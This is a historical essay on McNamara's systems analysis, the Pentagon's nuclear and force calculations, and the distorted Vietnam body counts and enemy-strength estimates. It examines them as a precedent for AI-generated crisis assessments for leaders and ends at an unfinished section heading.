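# McNamara's Systems Analysis and the Vietnam Metrics as a Precedent for AI Advice to Leaders in a Crisis

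## McNamara's Pentagon, the war in Vietnam and the warning drawn from them

Robert S. McNamara was the United States Secretary of Defense from January 1961 to February 1968, under Presidents John F. Kennedy and Lyndon B. Johnson. He made numerical analysis central to the Pentagon's decisions about weapons, forces and money. In the same years, the American military headquarters in Saigon reported the Vietnam War to its superiors largely in numbers, such as enemy dead, enemy strength and hamlets secured. The war went badly, and many of the numbers were wrong. McNamara's name has since become shorthand for leaders who trust what they can count and overlook the rest. Some people now apply this warning to artificial intelligence, particularly to systems that might tell a president what an adversary is about to do.

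McNamara's civilian analysts in Washington and the officers in Vietnam who compiled the war's statistics did different jobs, but people who draw the lesson tend to treat them as one group.

### McNamara and the Whiz Kids

McNamara studied economics and philosophy at Berkeley, earned a master's degree at Harvard's business school and returned there to teach in 1940. He entered the Army Air Forces as a captain in early 1943, according to the Department of Defense's official biography, *Robert S. McNamara*. There he worked on "statistical control", a system that the officer Charles "Tex" Thornton ran with the help of Harvard instructors. George Ball, who worked closely with McNamara as undersecretary of state, described it in an essay for The New York Review of Books. Thornton's team compared the combat records of two bombers, the B-17 and the B-24, and found the B-17 more effective, so factories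 could build fewer B-24s. Later in the war the team calculated that sending B-29s to the Pacific, instead of moving B-17s there from England, would save about 70 percent in lives, aircraft, fuel and ground crew. The system also had its own officers throughout an organization so that honest figures would reach the top. In Vietnam, by contrast, people often supplied the figures that measured their own work.

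When the war ended, Thornton offered himself and nine of his team to American companies as a group, and the Ford Motor Company hired them all. McNamara became Ford's president on November 9, 1960, the day after Kennedy won the election, and within five weeks he agreed to join the cabinet. He knew little about defense, but a remark Ball quotes about Ford, the Catholic Church and the Pentagon suggests that this did not worry him much: "Once you get a certain scale, they're all the same."

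The press and the public had called Thornton's team the "whiz kids", and the nickname passed to the young civilian analysts McNamara brought into the Pentagon. Many came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, became the Pentagon's comptroller, in charge of its budget. One of his first calls was to Alain Enthoven, a RAND economist then about thirty. In an interview for Johnson's presidential library, Enthoven (1968, *Oral History Transcript*) recalled leaving RAND out of frustration because its studies "seemed to be ending up in the files".

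*The Other Legacy of Robert McNamara* (Rej, 2016) quotes a 1958 paper in which Hitch argued that military problems are economic ones, about getting the most of something within limits on spending. Before the Whiz Kids arrived, the Pentagon had settled such questions through intuition, bargaining among the services and congressional politics, according to the introduction to an interview with Enthoven in American Heritage, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*. Many officers resented the change. General Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, complained in 1963 of "often over-confident, sometimes arrogant young professors" and doubted that many of them had the worldliness or motivation to stand up to the country's enemy.

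### The war in brief

The United States was defending South Vietnam against communist North Vietnam and a southern insurgency, the National Liberation Front, whose fighters Americans called the Viet Cong. The main dates, most of them from the Department of Defense biography, are these:

- **1961–1963.** Kennedy, with McNamara's agreement, raised the number of American military advisers from a few hundred to about 17,000.
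- **August 1964.** North Vietnamese vessels reportedly fired on two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Johnson ordered air strikes in return, and Congress gave him broad authority to use force.
- **1965.** The United States began Rolling Thunder, its long bombing campaign against North Vietnam, and sent large ground forces into combat in the South. By the end of 1967 it had committed 485,000 troops.
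- **November 29, 1967.** Johnson announced that McNamara would leave to run the World Bank.
- **Late January 1968.** Communist forces launched the Tet Offensive. They lost militarily, but the attacks made plain how far the war was from over.
- **February 29, 1968.** McNamara left office.

McNamara had resigned before Tet, chiefly because he had lost faith in the war. His doubts went back further. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the Army measured its progress in Vietnam, takes its title from a White House meeting on December 18, 1965, less than a year into the ground war. Johnson asked whether there was "no sure victory" whatever the military did. McNamara agreed and added, "We have been too optimistic."

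### The Systems Analysis Office and MACV

Enthoven's group in Washington became known as the Systems Analysis Office, and in 1965 its head gained the rank of assistant secretary. Systems analysis meant comparing different ways of reaching a stated objective by their estimated cost and effectiveness, and stating the assumptions openly. Enthoven disliked the office's name because most of its work was reviewing how many divisions, missiles and tactical aircraft the services asked for. Each service wanted more of its own forces and weapons, so McNamara needed advice from people who belonged to none of them.

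The office therefore dealt mostly with forces that would exist years later. Enthoven told the interviewer that the White House had never put him on call during a crisis. Colleagues had occasionally asked for calculations about the nuclear balance during the confrontations over Berlin and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but he had "never been at all close to the crisis operation business". The Vietnam work he described in most detail concerned supply. In 1966 he flew to Hawaii about once a month to check whether the factories were making enough bombs. At the end of 1968, analysis was still hardly used in military operations, and he wished it were used more.

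By then an official had good reason to distance his office from the war. Still, the Department of Defense biography similarly ties systems analysis mainly to weapons, force requirements and the budget. Some of Enthoven's analysts studied the ground war from Washington, but they had no command over it and did not run the reporting system they had to rely on.

That system belonged to the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam, or MACV, the American headquarters in Saigon. *MACV*, the Army's official history of the command (Cosmas, 2006), recounts that it opened in February 1962 as a small, temporary body to administer an aid program and directed more than half a million Americans by late 1967. General Paul Harkins led it until June 1964, when General William Westmoreland took over and held the post through the years of escalation.

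MACV put more effort into collecting data than into analyzing it, according to *Judging What's Vital*, a 2011 History News Network article on measuring progress in unconventional wars. The article reports that the Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored the security of each South Vietnamese hamlet every month, generated 90,000 pages of reports in an average month, and that the Army in Vietnam as a whole produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day. One MACV order, which the teaching site DocsTeach reproduces as *MACV Directive 88*, lists 110 "assessment metrics" for counterinsurgency. Few American officers knew the language or understood village politics, but they could at least work with force ratios and incident rates.

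It is unclear how much of this was McNamara's doing. He liked briefings full of statistics and had a startling memory for them, and his wishes may have led the military to count more than it otherwise would have. But the historian Edwin Moïse, in *The War in Numbers* (2024), doubts that the military would have relied much less on statistics without him, and notes that its briefings stayed heavy with figures long after he left.

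### Measuring progress without a front line

In a conventional war, commanders can largely tell from a map who is winning. Daddis compares Vietnam with the Normandy campaign of 1944, where Allied commanders could count the troops they had put ashore, the ground they held, the planned lines their units had crossed and the Germans they had killed or captured. Even in the worst weeks, when the advance stalled among the hedgerows, they could measure progress by counting hedgerows. These measures were consistent with one another because taking ground and destroying the German army both brought the end of the war closer.

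In South Vietnam, the insurgents mixed with the population, and there was no front line to push forward. American troops could take a stretch of jungle, but occupying it did not show that they were winning. Much of the Viet Cong's strength lay in its political organization in the villages, which a battle some miles away might leave untouched.

Although the war had no clear front line, McNamara insisted on measuring its progress. Since Harvard, he had held that a plan needs monitoring so that you can change either the plan or the objective if it is failing. In his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*, written with VanDeMark, he explains that the Pentagon could look for other variables to stand in for a front line. It tracked targets destroyed in the North, traffic on the enemy's supply route, prisoners, captured weapons and the body count, the reported number of enemy dead. McNamara grants that some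 things, such as honor and beauty, are hard to count, but argues that "things you can count, you ought to count." He also concedes that the reports were often misleading.

Part of the trouble was that the Americans' own efforts were the easiest thing to count. Officials could say exactly how many fortified hamlets they had built or how many goods they had delivered, but it was much harder to find out whether the government was gaining on the insurgency as a result. The counting sometimes also changed how people worked. *The War in Numbers* reports the complaint of a South Vietnamese naval officer whose boats patrolled the coast for smuggled weapons. In 1964 his American advisers began to judge the patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The crews went where fishing boats were most concentrated, to search many quickly, and spent less time in the waters where they were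 more likely to meet the enemy.

Popular accounts often reduce all this to the body count, which Daddis calls an inaccurate simplification. The range of MACV's reporting supports him. The command had many indicators but no way to tell which of them mattered, and with so many to choose from, almost anyone could find support for almost any view of the war.

### What an AI crisis assessment is

An AI crisis assessment is a judgment that an AI system wholly or partly produces for a leader about an adversary's intentions, its likely actions or the effects of the leader's options. The system might draft the whole assessment or supply a single estimate that human analysts include in their own briefing.

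In a hypothetical crisis, satellites have spotted a rival state moving missile launchers out of their shelters, and a president has two hours to respond. An aide brings in one page. At the top is an estimate from an AI system that has read the available intelligence, giving a 30 percent chance that the rival will attack within three days. Below it are three options, each with the estimated chance that it leads to war: 8 percent for a private warning, 14 percent for putting American forces on alert and 35 percent for a limited strike. A short paragraph of reasons follows. The figures are invented, but the format is plausible, and it consists mostly of probabilities of a kind that McNamara's analysts did not think they could provide. Asked about Soviet reactions to an American missile defense, Enthoven said that one could calculate what would follow from each possible reaction, but could not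 attach "any kind of meaningful numerical probability" to the reaction itself. That was a matter for the leader's judgment.

### Three claims to test

People who cite Vietnam as an argument against this kind of advice are making at least three claims, and each could be true or false regardless of the others.

1. Numbers made weak judgments about the war look rigorous, so that leaders trusted them more than they deserved.
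2. Numbers displaced dissenting and qualitative knowledge, such as what a district adviser or a reporter had seen but could not put in a table.
3. AI advice to leaders in a crisis will do the same.

The claim about false rigor requires evidence that someone with power believed bad figures, partly because they were figures. The claim about displacement requires evidence that dissent existed and lost out because it was not numerical, rather than because it was unwelcome. The claim about AI is a prediction, so even a perfect history of the 1960s could not settle it.

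Several kinds of evidence bear on the Vietnam claims. Planning documents record the analysts' methods and the assumptions they put before McNamara, but a memorandum in a file may have changed nobody's mind. Historians can compare MACV's field statistics with later, better figures to see how large the errors were, but not who was misled by them. Studies that officials secretly commissioned during the war show what the government could have known at the time, and whether careful counting could undermine the official account as well as support it. Surveys of officers, memoirs and histories address influence most directly, but many of the witnesses were explaining a lost war and had reputations to protect.

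The evidence on the prediction about AI is newer and less direct. Theory gives reasons why people might defer to a number, and why a number might become unreliable once careers depend on it, but no estimate of how often either happens. Experiments on people can isolate a cause by giving one group a number or a machine's recommendation, giving another group nothing, and comparing their decisions. However, few of the participants have ever run a government, and they have little at stake. Researchers can also put AI models through simulated crises, or score their forecasts against what later happened, but this tests the advice without the person receiving it. Military AI systems already in use or on trial involve both the advice and real staff officers working under real orders, but much of that record is secret.

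## How systems analysis worked, with nuclear forces as the example

A systems analysis usually started from a purchasing decision, such as which gun to put on a new tank. In *Models, Data, And War* (1980), a critique of defense studies, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, breaks the method into parts. The analyst states an objective, lists ways of reaching it, and estimates the cost of each. The analyst then picks a scale for measuring effectiveness, places each alternative on it, and applies a rule for choosing among them, called the criterion.

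In GAO's simplified tank example, the alternatives are a 90-millimeter gun and a 120-millimeter gun. Effectiveness is the range at which a gun has a 90 percent chance of destroying an enemy tank with its first shot. The smaller gun reaches a modest range for about a third of what the larger one costs, but with a bigger budget, the larger gun provides more range. Plotting range against cost for both guns doesn't settle the choice until someone fixes either the budget or the required performance. The gun with the most range per dollar may be too weak for the job, and no option offers both the most effectiveness and the least cost, since the least cost means buying nothing.

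The choice of objective could matter more than the arithmetic. Air Force leaders wanted the B-70, a bomber that would fly higher, faster and farther than earlier ones. Enthoven told American Heritage that the analysts opposed it because their aim was to have forces that could survive a Soviet attack and strike back. Bombers sat on relatively few bases, where missiles could destroy them. Polaris submarines could hide, and Minuteman missiles were in scattered concrete silos. The Air Force replied that it could launch bombers on a warning and call them back if the alarm was false. The analysts answered that bombers needed to launch early only because they were so vulnerable on the ground. The analysts' own cost estimate for the B-70 was also considerably higher than the Air Force's.

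The last step was to test the assumptions. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a textbook that grew out of RAND's courses for officers and officials, describes several ways to do this in its chapter on uncertainty. Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption to see whether the answer changes. In an a fortiori analysis, the analyst makes assumptions that are unfavorable to the preferred option and checks whether it still comes out ahead. The chapter also suggests buying time, information or flexibility. McNamara bought flexibility when he approved an extra Minuteman factory that the Pentagon expected never to use. The factory would save time if the Soviet missile force grew faster than predicted, and it cost much less than building the missiles in advance.

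The Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System connected this kind of comparison to the annual budget. McNamara argued that nobody could judge the right number of Polaris submarines from the Navy's budget alone, because Air Force bombers and missiles did the same job. His staff therefore drew up a five-year program that grouped forces and their costs by mission. GAO described the system's annual cycle in 1980. In the planning phase, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the threat and proposed forces without a spending limit. In the programming phase, the Secretary set limits for each of the next five years, the services proposed programs within them, and analysts in the Secretary's office compared the alternatives before the final decisions. Budgeting turned the first year of the approved program into the annual budget. McNamara held that choices on this scale could "no longer be intuitive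 or rely on past experience alone", though he added that the tools only assisted the decision.

### Assured destruction

Enthoven's office answered the question of how many nuclear weapons the United States needed with what he called a "flat-of-the-curve" argument. If you plot targets destroyed against money spent, the curve rises steeply and then levels off, because the first missiles have already hit everything worth hitting.

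The published figures come from *How Much Is Enough?*, the 1971 book in which Enthoven and his Pentagon colleague K. Wayne Smith defended their work. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book summarizes the figures. They are for a U.S. retaliation with the weapons left after a Soviet first strike. The unit is a warhead equivalent to one megaton, or a million tons of TNT, and only warheads that reach their targets are counted.

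| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| Gain from the second 100 | 6 percentage points | 13 percentage points |

The first hundred warheads kill an average of 0.15 percent of the population each, and the second hundred kill 0.06 percent each, or 40 percent as much. For industry, the average destroyed per warhead falls from 0.59 percent to 0.13 percent, or 22 percent as much. In systems analysis these are sharply diminishing returns, although the second hundred warheads would still kill 6 percent of the Soviet population, about 15 million people.

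The Pentagon had to decide how much destruction was enough before it could turn the curve into a requirement. Its criterion for "assured destruction" was the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Enthoven and Smith openly called this a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and said the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted it.

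The number of warheads required depended heavily on that judgment. If each additional warhead does less damage than the one before, destroying half of industry takes at most 85 warheads, killing 20 percent of the population takes at most 183, and killing 25 percent takes at least 267. Moving from the bottom to the top of the Secretary's own range therefore raises the requirement by at least 45 percent, and nothing in the curve favors either end. McNamara could see from the curve that going far beyond 200 warheads would add little destruction. The curve probably influenced the choice of criterion, since the criterion falls near the point where the returns shrink. But the curve could not show that this amount of destruction would deter an attack.

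The table starts with delivered warheads, so planners still had to estimate how many would survive the Soviet attack, work properly and get through. If half survived and four fifths of those reached their targets, for example, delivering 200 would take a force of 500. The table also gives a single figure for each outcome, though such figures can be very uncertain. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, compared executive-branch estimates of deaths from a Soviet attack on American land-based missiles. The low estimates ran from 1 to 3 percent of the US population and the high ones from 8 to 10 percent. OTA concluded that nobody could combine the studies into a "best estimate" range.

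The table's largest omission is the Soviet leadership. Deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders feared, what they thought an American president would do, and how they would behave if they believed war was coming anyway.

Still, assured destruction is a poor example of numbers hiding a weak judgment, because McNamara used the same figures in his annual statements to Congress and people debated them publicly at the time. Anyone who thought that the threat of killing 10 percent of the population would deter the Soviet Union, or that 40 percent would not, could see which number to dispute. The office also used its calculations to challenge the hope that missile defense would prevent mass deaths. It estimated that a nuclear war would kill very large numbers of Americans and Soviets whether the United States defended no cities, 25 cities or about 52.

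### Recounting the Soviet divisions

At the start of the 1960s, Western officials commonly said the Soviet Union had 175 army divisions, far more than NATO had. This imbalance was the main argument for keeping short-range nuclear weapons in Europe, since NATO's conventional forces seemed bound to lose.

Armies, however, differ in how many people and weapons they put into a division. An army of 600,000 could report 20 large divisions or 60 small ones. Enthoven's office questioned the familiar count of divisions and instead compared NATO with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, by counting soldiers, tanks and guns. The office needed no elaborate model to do this, and it found the two sides roughly equal.

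Few people welcomed the result, and Enthoven gave American Heritage several reasons. The military was used to counting units, and many people thought it was safer to overestimate an enemy than to underestimate one. Some saw a large enemy as a way to get larger forces, and suspected anyone with a lower estimate of wanting to disarm the United States. Enthoven argued that overestimating was dangerous because it discouraged NATO from improving its conventional forces, since the effort looked hopeless, and may have encouraged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to be more belligerent in 1961.

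This is Enthoven's account of his own office's success, and equal numbers of tanks do not guarantee an equal fight. But the case complicates the claim that numbers displaced other kinds of knowledge, because people kept relying on a crude number after a better one was available. In the mid-1980s Enthoven thought many people still preferred to believe NATO was hopelessly outnumbered, because the alternative threatened their interests.

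### Weak data and untested models

Analysts needed a way to combine soldiers, tanks and guns into one measure of strength. They usually used a "firepower index", which Stockfisch (1975) criticized in *Models, Data, and War*, a RAND study for the Air Force. The index gave each weapon a score. In the Army's 1973 manual for running field exercises, a rifle scored 1 at 300 meters, a machine gun 6, a tank 32, a TOW antitank missile 60 and an eight-inch howitzer 100. A unit's strength was the sum of these scores. For instance, a rifle company worth 540 points with artillery support worth 500 had a total of 1,040, which umpires could adjust if the defenders were dug in.

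Scores like these are useful for deciding who wins a training exercise. But analysts also used them in models of whole campaigns, and some took the index as a measure of how strong or effective real forces were. A ratio of 32 rifles to a tank seems to have little general meaning, since a tank's value depends on the terrain, the enemy and the troops around it. Stockfisch concluded that setting proper weights would require much more knowledge about war than anyone had. The ballistics data behind the scores also had major uncertainties, and there were almost no solid results from realistic field tests.

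Stockfisch also found that one organization could produce a figure with an unverified model, and another could then use it as a fact in its own model. To guard against this, Stockfisch suggested asking several questions about any number that reaches a decision-maker. Did someone measure it, or did a model produce it? Has anyone tested the model independently? If the number rests on people's judgments, whose judgments are they, and which institution did those people belong to? How did officials filter and combine the data as it moved up the bureaucracy?

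Five years later, GAO gave its own critique the same main title and took the argument further. It distinguished problems that science can settle from "squishy" ones, which have no well-defined mathematical form. Science can settle the range of an artillery shell. If a gun fires at 45 degrees and 412.3 feet per second, squaring the speed and dividing by gravity's 32.2 gives 5,280 feet, or one mile. Anyone can check the formula without knowing who wrote it. What forces NATO needs is a squishy question. Analysts with the same knowledge can build plausible models that lead to very different answers, and no one can verify or refute any of them. By this standard, assured destruction involved both kinds of problem, since a bomb's blast is largely a matter of physics but how much destruction deters a government is an extremely squishy question.

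One of GAO's examples is a computer model of a war in Europe. Armies rarely fight until one side is annihilated, so the model needed a rule for when a battle ends. Its users entered a "breakpoint", the percentage of casualties at which a side would withdraw or call off its attack. A small change to a single breakpoint could drastically change the model's policy implications, yet evidence from real battles contradicted the idea that casualty percentages explain why battles end. The model also left out weather, on the grounds that it would affect both sides equally, although bad weather that slowed an attacker could give the defender time to bring in reinforcements.

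A general who read only the final casualty figures would see none of this. The false-rigor claim describes this danger, and GAO warned that such studies could look scientific without having passed the normal tests of science. GAO did not show how often officials were fooled, and it had no doubt that quantitative methods had helped defense decisions. It advised making the assumptions visible and having decision-makers learn enough to question them. The Defense Department replied that its existing arrangements were satisfactory.

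Much of this would not have surprised the analysts. Quade and Boucher's textbook has a chapter on pitfalls, which include forgetting the question while absorbed in the model, neglecting subjective elements and letting the model replace the decision-maker. The chapter states that analysis is always incomplete, that measures of effectiveness are only approximate and that there is "no satisfactory way" to predict the future. Enthoven wrote that applying the tools in the Pentagon depended much more on judgment and common sense than most of the published literature suggested. Yet the textbook's preface claims that systems analysis, whatever its weaknesses, produces more reliable results "than any of its alternatives". An official who read only the preface could easily have trusted the method too much.

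People who knew the pitfalls of systems analysis still had reasons to fall into them. In fiscal year 1974, the Defense Department spent $176.1 million on studies and analysis. In *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management*, Stockfisch (1976) blamed the poor quality of this work on the struggle over budgets. The services competed for money through a central office that wanted analysis, so they supplied analysis that favored their own programs. With unproven data and untested models, they could reach widely different conclusions that all looked objective. Stockfisch considered the 1960s dispute between the Systems Analysis Office and the Army a particularly acute case of analysis being used for advocacy.

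Enthoven also thought that the services distorted information to protect their programs, but he proposed nearly the opposite remedy. Stockfisch wanted to give each service a fixed sum and more freedom to spend it, so that it would have less to gain from misleading Washington. Enthoven wanted stronger independent evaluators in the Secretary's office, because a service left to itself might never ask whether its weapons worked. He admitted that the evaluators would be useful only to a secretary who wanted to hear from them.

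The problems with the models outlasted both proposals. In early 1990, senior defense officials and officers received a draft of Davis and Blumenthal's *The Base of Sand Problem*, which RAND later published. The paper called the department's approach to developing and using combat models "fatally flawed".

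## Field statistics: body counts and estimates of enemy strength

In Vietnam, American officers could count the results of real battles, whereas the Pentagon's combat models rested on assumptions about hypothetical ones. The attrition strategy aimed to kill or capture enemy troops faster than the enemy could replace them, so the two figures that mattered most were how many troops the enemy had lost and how many it still had.

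### From the battlefield to Washington

After a fight, the soldiers involved searched the ground for enemy dead if they could, and their commander reported a number to headquarters. MACV based its figures for enemy losses mainly on these reports. It also put heavy pressure on commanders to report high counts, according to *The War in Numbers*, and officers who did not were less likely to be promoted. Exaggeration was common. Some officers counted civilians killed in the crossfire as enemy troops, and others made numbers up.

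H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, had commanded a battalion in Vietnam. Moïse quotes his account of the radio calls he used to get after a battle. When he said he didn't know the body count, the callers answered, "Well, make one up. We have to report a body count." Eventually he would say 250, just so they would stop asking.

MACV then added an estimate of unobserved losses to the body count. For every 100 known dead, it assumed that another 28 enemy soldiers would later die of their wounds or be permanently disabled. By 1967 it had raised the figure to 35. A fabricated count of 250 dead would have become 320 losses under the old rule and about 338 under the new one.

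The analysts in Washington started with a worse rule for estimating enemy losses. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects the Systems Analysis Office's monthly articles on the war. In January 1967 the office was adding 50 losses for every 100 dead, and one unrecorded deserter for every defector. A military intelligence conference then lowered the 50 to 35 and rejected the extra deserters. It also decided to count only prisoners in camps, because the earlier figures covered everyone the troops had detained, including innocent civilians. The office's estimate of enemy losses in 1966 fell by 550 a week, to 1,730, although the body count had not changed.

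Some figures were wrong without anyone lying. Until late 1967, MACV's count of South Vietnamese combat deaths covered only men who died promptly after being hit. When MACV included those who died in medical care, the total for 1966 rose from 9,469 to 11,953. For nearly two years, then, it had counted enemy soldiers who might have died of wounds but left out South Vietnamese soldiers who certainly had. The low figures encouraged Americans to complain that the South Vietnamese army was not doing its share of the fighting. The weekly count of American dead was accurate, but the daily figure Johnson received covered only deaths whose paperwork had arrived in time. He probably didn't know that it was often well short.

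### Did the errors cancel out?

In November 1967 the Systems Analysis Office listed several things that also made the body count too low: the enemy made great efforts to recover its dead, jungle and swamp hid bodies, sniper fire made searching dangerous, and artillery and aircraft killed people where no one could search. Moïse thinks fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where American or South Vietnamese troops could have counted them. Many must also have died of disease. On this argument, the deaths nobody could count at least roughly balanced the ones officers invented, and may have outnumbered them.

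The United States claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers were killed in action from 1965 to 1972. Vietnam's government later put its side's losses for the whole war at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. The two claims are compatible, so the American total may have been about the right size even though the process that produced it was corrupt. But the Vietnamese figures are rounded to the nearest hundred thousand and are probably rough estimates themselves.

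The Systems Analysis Office tried to get around the problem by using captured enemy records, such as strength reports, mess accounts and medics' notebooks. Its analysts calculated a monthly death rate from these and applied it to MACV's estimate of total enemy strength. One unit of 596, for example, recorded 67 deaths in six months, or 1.9 percent a month. MACV had already tried this method and got about 58,000 enemy dead for 1966, close to the body count of 55,524. But it had treated every record as covering a single month, which would put that unit's monthly death rate at 11.2 percent.

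The office's own estimates varied widely. In January 1968, using 84 documents, it estimated that 127,400 enemy troops had died in action from 1965 to 1967, against an official 179,100. Yet its figure for total losses, 386,200, was a third higher than the official one because it included disease and many more deserters. By October the analysts had 136 documents and had extended the period to June 1968. They put deaths in action at 138,100 and total losses at 231,900, each about half the official figure. Much of the reversal came from a lower estimate of guerrilla desertion. The analysts had used seven records to estimate that about 4.5 percent of guerrillas deserted every month. With twelve records, they lowered the rate to about 0.5 percent, which removed 98,400 deserters from the estimate. They also dropped 96,500 losses to disease because they could no longer document them.

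These records are a problem for Moïse's argument, since an enemy unit would normally know about its own men killed by bombs, even where no American saw them die. If the records were typical, the body count was higher than the enemy's total battle deaths, including those no American saw. However, the analysts multiplied their loss rates by MACV's strength figures, which were too low, so at the same loss rates the enemy would have lost more men than the analysts estimated. The errors plausibly canceled out, at least roughly, but the evidence is too weak to show how closely.

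Even a correct total would have been a poor guide for commanders. If an infantry battalion killed 20 enemy soldiers but reported 60, and bombs killed 40 more whom nobody found, the reported total of 60 would be correct. But a general comparing the two methods would credit the infantry with all 60 deaths and the bombers with none, and might promote the battalion commander and order more such operations. The general couldn't trust a trend either, since a rising count could mean more fighting or just more pressure to report success. And to the extent that the dead were civilians, killing them did not shrink the enemy's army.

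### The order-of-battle dispute

Attrition also required an estimate of the enemy's strength, since the loss of 5,000 troops matters far more to an army of 50,000 than to one of 500,000. MACV kept this figure in its order of battle, the official estimate of the enemy's units and total strength. The first version, in 1962, listed about 20,000 troops and at least 100,000 irregulars (guerrillas and village militia). General Harkins wanted the enemy to look weak and tried to limit increases. In July 1964, a month after Westmoreland replaced him, MACV raised the figures substantially, partly by adding units it had suspected for years to exist.

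By January 1966 MACV had a team working on the order of battle, and it studied the regular combat units fairly carefully. It also had to supply numbers for everyone else, including 103,573 irregulars and 39,175 "political" personnel, who ran the Communist Party and the areas it controlled. The figure for irregulars rose to 112,760 in May 1966, but otherwise neither figure changed until October 1967. Moïse argues that these precise numbers rested on so little study that they hardly deserved to be called guesses. MACV nevertheless added them to its figures for regular troops and increasingly gave the total to the press.

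Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, went to Vietnam, read stacks of raw reports and concluded in December 1966 that the enemy had about 600,000 people. He later described himself as a lone voice. Ford, a former CIA officer, disputes this in his 1998 history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. He writes that many of Adams's colleagues also thought MACV's total was much too low, though the agency's formal estimators did not accept Adams's highest figures. McNamara had doubts too, and in April 1967 he took the extraordinary step of asking the CIA, a civilian agency, for its own regular estimates of enemy strength.

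MACV's intelligence staff had reached a similar view. In May its chief, General Joseph McChristian, was ready to double the political figure and raise the guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland was worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and he blocked the change. The main totals in the dispute were these:

| Date | Who gave the figure | Enemy strength | Who it covered |
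|---|---|---|---|
| December 1966 | Adams | 600,000 | All categories |
| May 1967 | CIA, to the State Department | About 500,000, perhaps more | All categories |
| Mid-1967 | MACV, to the press | 297,000 | All categories, with the old figures |
| August 1967 | MACV's deputy commander, in a cable | 420,000–431,000 | Total with militias included |
| October 1967 | MACV | 235,852 | No militias or political personnel |
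| November 1967 | National intelligence estimate | 188,000–208,000 | Regular forces and guerrillas |

General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, sent the August cable. He warned that MACV had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the higher total. He proposed leaving the militias out of the count. General Phillip Davidson, McChristian's successor, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total above the one the press already had.

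Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, wanted a single agreed figure for enemy strength in a national intelligence estimate, the agencies' joint report to the president. In September he sent his special assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon to settle the number. Carver cabled back that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", to keep the total under 300,000. The colonel who ran MACV's order-of-battle section had privately told another CIA analyst, George Allen, that he believed the figure was 500,000 but could not accept it. According to Allen, Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification program, told Carver over dinner: "Whatever the true O/B figure is, is beside the point." Komer was afraid that someone would leak the figure.

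After three days of argument Carver gave in. On September 14 the two sides agreed to count 249,000 military personnel, list 85,000 political personnel separately and give no number for the militias. Participants disagree about whether Helms ordered Carver to give in. Helms recalled no such order, but said he had wanted the question settled and had not cared which figures they chose. The final estimate in November was lower still. The previous year's estimate had put the enemy at 285,000 to 305,000, so a hurried reader could easily have thought the enemy had lost close to 100,000 troops. The text explained that the categories had changed and that the enemy's full organization was considerably larger, but the CIA history notes that this explanation was buried deep in the document.

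MACV had some real arguments. Evidence about part-time militias was thin, the militias were hard to classify, and MACV considered them unimportant in battle. R. Jack Smith, the CIA's head of intelligence analysis, thought it would be intellectually dishonest to insist on the higher figure when the evidence behind it was so "spongy". The CIA's Saigon station argued that the Viet Cong could draw on 2.5 to 3 million people in the territory they controlled, many of whom did part-time work that full-time soldiers did in the allied armies. Comparing the two sides by headcount was therefore misleading. An honest report could have explained this and given a wide range. But Abrams and Komer's arguments were about how a larger number would look, and MACV's estimates chief, Colonel Daniel Graham, later admitted to Allen that he had never believed the 300,000 figure.

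The pressure also affected the categories that MACV kept. In August Davidson told his officers that the guerrilla figure "must take a steady and significant downward trend", which he said reflected the enemy's true condition. MACV's estimate of guerrilla strength fell from 126,200 to 71,700 over 1967. Within months there was pressure to lower the figures for North Vietnamese regulars too, just as large numbers were moving south for the Tet Offensive. On January 31, 1968, as the offensive began, MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. A month later it quietly revised this to 77,800, and by July to 93,501. By the July count, the original figure had missed about two in every five men. Moïse thinks that if MACV had acknowledged the buildup, officials might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously.

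In March 1968 General William DePuy told a group of Johnson's senior outside advisers that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, a diplomat and former Supreme Court justice, needed no secret information to find a contradiction in MACV's figures. He compared its low figure for enemy strength with its high figures for enemy killed and wounded, which together left almost no enemy troops, and asked, "Who, then, are we fighting?"

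The public first learned of the dispute that month, when *The New York Times* published a story based on leaked documents. Adams wrote a longer account for *Harper's* in 1975, which became the basis for the CBS documentary *The Uncounted Enemy* (1982). Westmoreland sued Adams and CBS for libel. At the trial, which began in late 1984, McChristian and the former head of the order-of-battle section testified that the 300,000 limit had been political and that the true figure was almost certainly much higher. Westmoreland dropped the suit in early 1985, before the jury reached a verdict.

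In an annotated bibliography on the dispute, Moïse judges that the program proved its central charge, that officers had deliberately distorted the estimates, but assumed too readily that this kept the White House in the dark. Johnson seems to have known things that the program implied he didn't. The CIA history supports this. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, had warned him that the press might seize on the "previous underestimate" and accuse the administration of misleading the public again. This makes the dispute a weaker example of false rigor, at least where Johnson is concerned, because officials defended the total mainly for its effect on the press and Congress. The count of North Vietnamese regulars is the stronger example, since the February correction apparently never reached the White House. The CIA's analysts had plenty of numbers, but lost the dispute because their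 superiors gave those numbers up.

### A war with too many indicators

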